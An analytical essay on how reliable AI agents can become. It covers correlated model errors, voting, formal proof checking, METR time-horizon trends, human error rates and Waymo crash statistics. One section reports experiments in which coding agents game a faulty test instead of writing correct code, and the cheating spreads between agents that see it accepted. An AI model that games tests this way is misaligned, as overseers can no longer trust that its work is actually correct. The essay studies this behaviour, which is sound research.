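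Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap AI-written code has led people to try it again. But language models may share more mistakes than students do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Among the models that got a question wrong, 87% on average picked the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. If the overlap keeps growing with accuracy, better models will gain less from voting.

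Combining models chosen for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), more varied groups of models gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard exam. Most of that reduction came from questions on which the varied groups reached no majority, and those groups also gave slightly fewer correct answers.

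A vote without a majority can be useful if the system can stop. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. Railway signals near Gothenburg, Sweden, turn red when two programs disagree.

An agent's owner could do the same with two agents, letting the system act only when they agree and sending the other tasks to a person. If each agent is wrong on 10% of tasks, and their errors are independent, at most 1% of tasks go wrong and at least 18% go to a person. This system needs only two agents, but it is no better protected against a mistake that both make.

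### Agents that copy each other

Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart, but agents in a team often read each other's work, which can create new common-cause failures. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

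When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. If three agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, a majority would cheat about 1.4% of the time. But if one agent goes first and the other two see its work marked as accepted, at least one of them will nearly always cheat when the first does. A majority vote would then go wrong about 7% of the time, no better than a single agent.

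Rejecting cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record then cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings were more effective. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 after an honest agent had posted a warning and to two after a second warning.

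These rates depend heavily on the model and the set-up. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They are still a good reason for designers to collect votes before any agent sees another's answer.

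The faulty test contributed to the cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and weren't told this.

### Checks that let only correct work through

If a check accepts only correct work, the agent can retry until its work passes. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and after ten attempts only about one task in 1,000 remains unfinished. Those tasks are late or unfinished, but the agent delivers no incorrect work. Pass@k is the right measure in this case.

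The result is only as good as the check. If the agent is right with probability p, and the check passes a share f of wrong answers but every right one, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

When f is 1%, 1% of accepted answers are wrong for an agent that is right half the time, and 8% are wrong for an agent that is right 10% of the time. If the agent can't do the task at all, every accepted answer is wrong.

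A proof checker, a small program that verifies each logical step of a formal proof, comes close to the ideal check. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense" when the checker rejects every invalid proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. An agent with a success rate of 99.9% per theorem would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting them all right on the first attempt. With a checker to find mistakes, Claude can try again when a proof fails.

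Engineers can use the same method on software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found long-hidden bugs along the way. Such work used to take experts years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The checker verifies every line, so nobody has to read the proofs to trust them.

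A proof also avoids the statistical limits on testing, because it covers every possible input, including the rare ones on which failures tend to cluster. But it holds only for the stated properties and conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 particular test programs, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program will exit normally, with no crash or memory error. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) announced a proof covering a whole program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor.

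A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break unwritten rules about how software should behave and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. A refund program with a proof of this kind could still pay the wrong customer. To rule that out, someone would have to specify exactly what a correct refund is. Tolmach and Klaus say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing such specifications has become the bottleneck now that proofs are getting easier to produce.

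### Which tasks allow it

A task is easy to split if each step needs little information from the others. Voting suits a task if its answers are short enough to compare and the right answer is the most common one. Machine checking requires a definition of success precise enough for a computer to test.

| Task | Split into steps | Vote | Machine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
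| Mathematical proof | Yes | Rarely needed | Yes |
| Showing that code can't crash | Yes | Rarely needed | Yes, for a stated model of the computer |
| Reading figures from an invoice | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the totals must add up |
| Refund under written rules | Partly | Yes, before the money moves | Partly: the amount, but not what the customer meant |
| Deciding whether a claim is fraudulent | Partly | Weak if the models share a bias | No |
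| Writing a strategy report | With difficulty | No, since no two drafts match | No |

Agents can vote on an action such as a refund if each only proposes what to do and the system carries out the winning proposal once. This is harder to arrange for much office work, where the agent has to ask a customer questions and each answer changes what it should do next. Separate attempts soon stop being comparable.

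Many jobs also mix steps that a computer can check with steps that require judgement. Suppose a computer can check nine of an agent's ten steps perfectly, and the tenth is a judgement that the agent gets right 95% of the time. The job then succeeds at most 95% of the time, or 1.3 nines, even if the other nine steps never fail.

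## Studies of how fast reliability is improving

When neither voting nor checking can catch an agent's mistakes, the agent becomes more reliable only if its model improves. The best-known evidence of how fast models are improving is METR's time horizon series, which tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete. Estimating how much failure rates have fallen from the growth in task length requires an assumption about how the two are related, and different assumptions give very different answers.

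### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gets from test runs to a time horizon in five steps:

1. It pays skilled contractors to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it mostly relies on experts' estimates.
2. It runs the agent on each task six times and scores every run as a pass or a fail.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and correct the scores.
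4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The roughly 230 tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check each result. They take people between a second and a little over 20 hours. The contractors start with no background on the project, so a two-hour task would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person.

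The curve is a logistic one. A March 2026 note from METR gives its formula, which can be rearranged as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and METR fits it separately for each model. Setting the success rate to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

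Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. If β had been 1, its 80% horizon would have been three hours.

### Horizons and doubling times

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an even shorter doubling time for the latest models, about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. According to the post, the speed-up might come from METR's choice of tasks, since AI companies put disproportionate effort into coding.

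Progress at this pace has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she revisited her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

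The interval is so wide because the tasks had become too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and the reported task length is for 50% success, it matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast. The task length is a rougher figure than earlier ones because most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

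Agents did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design AI tests that its staff could use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. They rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from a year earlier, when every model was "clearly below" it. In Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on them.

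### Why there is no 99% horizon

Time horizons at 50% or 80% success aren't much use to someone who needs 99.9% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

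That guess is reasonable, but it extrapolates far beyond the data. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% adds 0.4 nines, and raising it from 80% to 99.9% adds another 2.3.

Even the 80% figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. In the March note, METR's analyst fitted the same results with other reasonable curves. Some doubled the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, and others cut its 50% horizon by up to 35%. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and METR's usual curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

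An agent that became more dependable on easy work could appear to get worse on METR's headline measure, the 50% horizon. When the analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 also falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if the tasks that METR has made public are excluded. The human times are noisy too, with about one in five contractor attempts off by more than a factor of three. Correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizon by 25 to 40% and raise the 80% horizon by about 10%, though the analyst is very unsure of both numbers.

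The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

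### The half-life model

Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failing per minute of human working time, offers a way to estimate horizons at the success rates that METR can't measure. An agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

success rate = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is its 50% horizon. The longest task it can do at a success rate of q is then

T50 × log₂(1/q)

For a 16-hour horizon and a q of 80%, multiplying 16 hours by log₂(1.25), or 0.32, gives about five hours. The table shows the same calculation for higher success rates and compares the results with METR's curve for Opus 4.6.

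| Success rate | Half-life model, 16-hour horizon | Half-life model, 12-hour horizon | METR's curve for Opus 4.6, 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 1 minute | 0.4 seconds |

The values below the 80% row are calculated, not measured. The last two columns start from the same 50% horizon but differ by a factor of about 160 at 99.9%. A task that takes a person 0.4 seconds is also shorter than any in METR's set, so no data support the logistic curve at that point. The 99.9% horizon is also extremely sensitive to the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon were twice as long, as some of METR's alternative curves suggest, the 99.9% horizon would rise from 0.4 seconds to 12.

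### Is the risk really constant?

METR's later data support Ord's decision to drop the assumption of constant risk. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 10% as long as its 50% horizon, or 17% after the correction for noisy human times. Constant risk would imply 32%.

METR's alternatives to the logistic curve included a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. Its shape parameter equals 1 if the risk of failure is constant and is less than 1 if the risk declines over time. The two horizons METR got from this curve for Opus 4.6 imply a shape of about 0.5, which means the risk per minute halves each time the task gets four times longer. The Weibull curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as the logistic one, so METR's data don't show which is right.

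Repeated runs of the same tasks are stronger evidence. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5's six runs either all succeeded or all failed about two-thirds of the time. If GPT-5 had faced the same constant risk of failure on all of these tasks, its runs would have agreed on fewer than one task in ten. Most failures at this length therefore happen because a particular task is too hard for the agent, not because the agent has been working long enough for something to go wrong.

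Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of two to 30 minutes, then rose again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

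The half-life model implies that an agent could reach 99.9% reliability on each piece of work if the pieces were short enough. In that model, an agent with a long horizon fails about one-fifteenth as often on a two-minute task as on a 30-minute one. If Fithian is right, it would fail almost as often on the two-minute task, so cutting work into shorter pieces would do little to raise its success rate on each piece.

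### From longer tasks to more nines

For someone who already has a job in mind, the more useful question is how quickly the failure rate falls on tasks of a fixed length. Under the half-life model, the failure rate on a task much shorter than the horizon is very close to

0.69 × t/T50

When an agent's time horizon grows tenfold, its failure rate on tasks of a given length falls tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the long-run doubling time of seven months and 14 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

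METR's logistic curve gives a slower pace. On short tasks, a model's failure rate on this curve is about (t/h)^β, where t is the task length, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. The horizon therefore has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/β) to add a nine of reliability. At Opus 4.6's slope, that factor is 48. METR also tried a version with one slope for all models, which predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than any other curve. The horizons from that version for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.84 and a factor of 16.

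| Curve | Growth in horizon for one nine | Months per nine, doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 10 times | 23 | 14 | 12 |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 16 times | 28 | 17 | 14 |
| Logistic, slope of Opus 4.6 | 48 times | 39 | 24 | 20 |
| Weibull, shape of Opus 4.6 | about 100 times | 47 | 29 | 24 |

These are also calculations, and they assume that the slope stays the same as models improve. They depend only on the doubling time and the slope, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor wouldn't change them. If an agent succeeds on 90% of some kind of task and its owner needs 99.9%, the calculated wait is between two and nearly eight years.

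METR's note also includes a curve that multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on even trivial tasks. On this curve, an agent's reliability can't exceed 99.5%, or about 2.3 nines, however long its time horizon grows.

### Checking the calculation against τ-bench

Published results for τ-bench allow a rough check. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks. GPT-5 came out 15 months later. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though from very different starting points. The check therefore assumes that the horizon for customer service grew at the same rate as the one for software, which gives the following success rates for GPT-5.

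| Curve | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 89% | 96% |
| Logistic, slope of Opus 4.6 | 79% | 87% |

GPT-5 scored 77% on the original retail tasks and 81% after Cuadron and colleagues had corrected them. The forecast using the slower doubling time and the flatter curve comes closest to these scores. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one test, different researchers ran each model, and GPT-4o might also have scored higher on the corrected tasks. But it suggests that gaining one nine of reliability every 14 months is too optimistic for this kind of work.

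### Agents on real research tasks

Progress also looks slower in data from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

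An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 82% of three-hour tasks on METR's curve for Opus 4.6, and 95% under the half-life model. If OpenAI's agents were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, 46% is far below both figures. METR has found similar drops, with agents doing worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts figures from OpenAI and Google into 80% horizons. Faisal gives the results as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026, although four months is a short time to judge a trend.

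Naam's largest ratios are less convincing. For these, Naam compares the companies' figures with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, inferred from Epoch's index of benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is only about 40 hours, and the 80% horizon has usually been between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. Astra's 80% horizon would therefore be four to ten hours.

Critics have also objected that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes on METR's curve. If, hypothetically, 15% of its tasks had no solution, it would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would drop to about seven minutes. Naam's gap could therefore come partly from impossible requests rather than weak agents. An employer still has to deal with those requests, but a better model wouldn't necessarily help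 unless it could identify and flag them.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the slow progress of driverless cars a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. His guess of two or three nines in five years works out to 20 to 30 months per nine, well within the range calculated from METR's trend. If horizons keep growing exponentially and the slope stays the same, an agent gains the same number of nines every year. A team that puts in the same effort each year would also do so under Karpathy's rule. But AI companies have been using more people, computing power and AI assistance every year, which would shorten the time per nine even if the work per nine stayed the same.

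Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents are on track for three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%). They also reject a straight-line extrapolation of their reliability scores, which would put full reliability about three years away.

Simple arithmetic supports the objection to projecting reliability along a straight line, which implies an unrealistic pace of improvement near 100%. Suppose a success rate of 85% rises by five points a year, reaching 100% after three years. It would take one year to reach the first nine (90%) and another 1.8 years to reach the second (99%). The third, fourth and fifth nines would all follow within the next 73 days.

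Their doubt about three to five nines is harder to assess, because METR measures how long a task an agent can complete at a fixed success rate, while the Princeton team measures how consistently an agent behaves on a fixed set of tasks. An agent could improve a lot on one measure and very little on the other.

If a new agent has ten times its predecessor's horizon and a curve with the same slope, it does three-hour tasks as well as the old agent did 18-minute ones, and METR would record a tenfold gain. The new agent would look as unreliable as the old one if test designers switched to tasks ten times longer, but someone who used it for the same 18-minute tasks would see far fewer failures. This explains how people can watch the same models improve and disagree about whether they are becoming dependable, but it can't account for the nearly flat scores in the Princeton study, which used the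 same tasks throughout.

The evidence for fast progress covers a longer period. The trend in time horizons has held since 2019 and has, if anything, sped up, and forecasters who expected slower progress have had to raise their forecasts. The evidence for doubting fast progress bears more directly on reliability, because it comes from repeated runs and from work that people actually wanted done.

### Data that would decide it

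The disagreement depends largely on whether the occasional failures on easy tasks disappear as horizons grow. If an agent's 50% horizon rises from 16 hours to 160, then under the half-life model its success rate on ten-minute tasks goes from 99.3% to 99.93%, a gain of one nine. If the agent also fails one task in 200 for reasons unrelated to length, its success rate goes from 98.8% to 99.4%, a gain of a third of a nine. METR's 50% horizon would be nearly the same in both cases.

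A thousand different ten-minute tasks would be enough to distinguish the two agents, since the second would fail about six and the first probably one or none. METR has only about 230 tasks, and they range in length from a second to 20 hours. The answer keys would also need an error rate far below one in 200.

Running successive models several times on those same tasks would show whether agents are becoming steadier or only more capable. Agents are becoming steadier if newer models never fail tasks that earlier ones sometimes failed. The Princeton team's doubts would stand if the gains come from tasks that earlier models failed every time. Companies could help by publishing why their agents fail on real work, counting impossible requests separately.

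## Field records of people and driverless cars

Companies don't publish much about how often their employees fail at real work either. Some defenders of agents argue that an employer should compare an agent with the person it would replace, not with an aircraft, and needn't demand three nines (99.9% success) from the agent if that person doesn't reach it.

### How often people make mistakes

The best measurements of human error cover short, repetitive work. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, by Garza and colleagues, pooled studies of errors in medical research data. People who typed values from a form into a database got 0.29% of the fields wrong. Typing everything twice and resolving the differences cut this to 0.14%. When people first had to find the values in a patient's medical record, they got 6.6% wrong.

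*National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies* (Flynn, Barker and Carnahan, 2003) reports that observers compared 4,481 filled prescriptions with the original orders and found 77 errors, an error rate of 1.7%.

Nuclear engineers also need error rates for work that is too rare or too dangerous to observe thousands of times, so they use tables of estimates. THERP, which Swain and Guttmann set out in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), splits a job into steps and gives each an error probability. HEART, which Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, starts from a base rate for the type of task and raises it for bad conditions:

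error rate = base rate × ((m − 1) × a + 1)

Here m is the most a condition can multiply the error rate, and a is how strongly the condition applies, from 0 to 1. Following a procedure with some checking has a base error rate of 0.3%. A severe shortage of time can multiply that by up to 11. At half strength it multiplies the rate by 6, which gives 1.8%. THERP's numbers rely heavily on expert judgement, and HEART's come from Williams's reading of earlier research, so neither set is a direct measurement of people at work.

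| Work | Errors | Nines | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing from a form, once | 0.29% of fields | 2.5 | Pooled studies |
| Typing from a form, twice | 0.14% of fields | 2.9 | Pooled studies |
| Extracting data from medical records | 6.6% of fields | 1.2 | Pooled studies |
| Filling prescriptions | 1.7% of prescriptions | 1.8 | Observers in 50 pharmacies |
| Following a long checklist, ticking off each step | 0.3% of steps skipped | 2.5 | THERP estimate |
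| Complex task needing skill and understanding | 16% of tasks | 0.8 | HEART estimate |
| GAIA questions | 8% of questions | 1.1 | Test of volunteers |
| WebArena website tasks | 22% of tasks | 0.7 | Test of graduate students |
| OSWorld computer tasks | 28% of tasks | 0.6 | Test of students |

The objection holds for plain error rates. None of these figures reaches three nines, and the best are rates per field or per step. A typist who gets 0.29% of fields wrong has about a one in four chance of making at least one error on a form with 100 fields, a reliability of about 0.6 nines per form.

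The benchmark scores are weaker evidence about employees, because the OSWorld students had never used the software in the test, whereas an accounts clerk uses the same few programs every day. Faults in the tests may also have caused some of the students' failures.

People do much better if only serious errors count. Flynn and colleagues judged five of the 77 dispensing errors clinically important, which is one in about 900 prescriptions, or a success rate of just under three nines. Human performance can therefore be a strict standard for an agent. An agent that got 5% of prescriptions wrong would match the pharmacies only if no more than one in 45 of its errors was clinically important, compared with about one in 15 of theirs.

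### Whether an agent's mistakes are worse

A person might do less damage than an agent with the same error rate. One common argument for this is that people notice and correct mistakes, and there is good evidence that they catch each other's. In *How Many Hospital Pharmacy Medication Dispensing Errors Go Undetected?* (2006), Cina, Gandhi and colleagues followed 140,755 doses that technicians had filled at a US hospital. The technicians got 3.6% wrong. Pharmacists caught 79% of those errors in their routine check, leaving undetected errors in 0.75% of doses. The check added about 0.7 of a nine of reliability.

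But an employer could have the same pharmacist check an agent's work. The ability to catch one's own mistakes is more distinctive of people, but the typing figures count only the errors left in the database, not the typos people fixed. They already include much of the benefit of self-correction, so giving people extra credit for it would count that part twice.

People fail in different ways only to some extent, so colleagues can share an employee's blind spot. Knight and Leveson's student programmers worked separately but made many of the same mistakes. THERP also allows for shared mistakes. If a second person would normally miss an error with probability p but depends heavily on the first, THERP raises that probability to (1 + p)/2, so a checker who normally misses 10% of errors would miss 55%.

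Copies of one AI system have more in common than human colleagues do, so many of them can fail at once. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many driverless taxis from Waymo, which Alphabet owns, stopped where they were and jammed major intersections (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). An average failure rate per trip does not show that hundreds of failures can happen in one evening.

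Workplaces have had decades to adapt to human mistakes. Double entry exists because people mistype, and the hospital's pharmacists check doses because technicians pick up the wrong drug. These checks work on human errors and may work less well on an agent's, though that is mostly an assumption. Driverless cars offer some support for it. Zipper lists mistakes that human drivers would rarely make, such as driving into flood water or through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told him that about 95% of the situations in which these cars fail or crash are routine for people.

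### Waymo's record against human drivers

Driving is the best case for testing human performance as a standard for AI, because Waymo's cars have operated for years without a driver on streets where people also drive. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

The figure for human drivers comes from police records and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the number of injury crashes because an estimated 32% are never reported to police. For its own cars, it counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

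The rounded rate implies about 182 injury crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles. That is a reduction of 79 to 85% if the human rate is exact. The human rate isn't exact, but without its correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that cause a serious injury or death. Its cars had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because the count is so small, the interval is wider, roughly 85 to 99%.

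These are a company's figures about its own product, but an outside group has reached a similar result. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, read operators' reports of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 for *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Many of the incidents were trivial, and the researchers judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%). They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries (68 to 89%).

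The two analyses agree closely on the ratio of human to Waymo injury crash rates, but not on the rates themselves. Teoh and colleagues estimate 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, both well under half of the rates in Waymo's analysis. For human drivers in San Francisco, they estimate 1.27, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Teoh and colleagues used police records without adding unreported crashes, and covered the whole urban area instead of giving more weight to the streets where Waymo drives. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure people far less often than human drivers do is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of nines of reliability.

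### Empty cars, remote staff and two deaths

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers crashes above a minimum severity across all US operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

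That gap is in how often a crash causes an injury, not how often cars crash. In the IIHS data, 15 of the 33 crashes with occupied Waymo cars involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 6 of the 31 with empty ones. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, the 81% reduction would shrink to about 74%. Waymo also notes that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off.

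Remote staff are harder to account for, and the crash figures cover the cars and their remote staff together. Waymo says these staff give a car extra information when it meets something confusing. Zipper writes that the staff occasionally take the controls, and quotes a journalist, Junko Yoshida, who says nobody seems to know how many there are per car. An outside auditor found that Waymo's programme followed industry practice, but that finding doesn't show how often the cars need help.

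Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants companies to restart their count of miles driven after each major software update, because an update could make the cars much more dangerous overnight. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had been driving past stopped school buses, which adds to the crash rate only if a car hits someone.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, makes the most alarming comparison. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million. Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either crash. With only two crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in about 18 million miles to one in about 520 million, which is too wide to support a conclusion. Raifman agrees that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to settle the question.

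### How many miles would settle it

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock used the calculation behind the rule of three to show that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

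Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, about ten times as far as that imaginary fleet, and must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026. But those miles included two fatal crashes. Counting each as one death, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to support the same claim.

Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If their death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles. Koopman's estimate is lower, at about 2 billion miles for a clear comparison. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 2 billion miles in about eight years.

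Injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured much sooner. Kalra and Paddock put the minimum distance at 3.9 million injury-free miles, which is why Waymo can have convincing evidence about injuries but not yet about deaths.

### The record in nines

A rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 6.2 nines of reliability per mile. A trip is more like an agent's task than a mile, which is an arbitrary unit. Waymo (2023) reported over 700,000 passenger trips that year, and the IIHS figures imply about 9 million driverless miles, so the average was roughly 13 miles per trip, including miles driven without passengers.

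| What counts as a failure | Per million miles | Nines per mile | One in how many trips | Nines per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 8.0 | 7 million | 6.8 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 6.2 | 115,000 | 5.1 |
| Any crash worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 5.9 | 60,000 | 4.8 |
| Any reported incident on a public road | 7.4 | 5.1 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| Any injury, human drivers | 3.77 | 5.4 | 20,000 | 4.3 |

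The first two rows and the last use Waymo's figures, and the other two use the IIHS data. If a call for remote help counted as a failure, the number of nines could be much lower still. A hypothetical car that needed help on one trip in 100 would have only two nines.

At 25 miles an hour, these rates work out to about one injury crash per 60,000 hours for Waymo and one per 11,000 hours for human drivers. If every injury crash counted as a dangerous failure, both would miss SIL 1, the least strict industrial safety level, which allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. People accept human drivers even though their rate is about nine times that limit.

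Waymo's cars don't cause most of these crashes, however. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64 they counted. If that share also holds for injury crashes, mistakes by Waymo's cars injure someone about once in 380,000 hours, which would be within the SIL 1 range.

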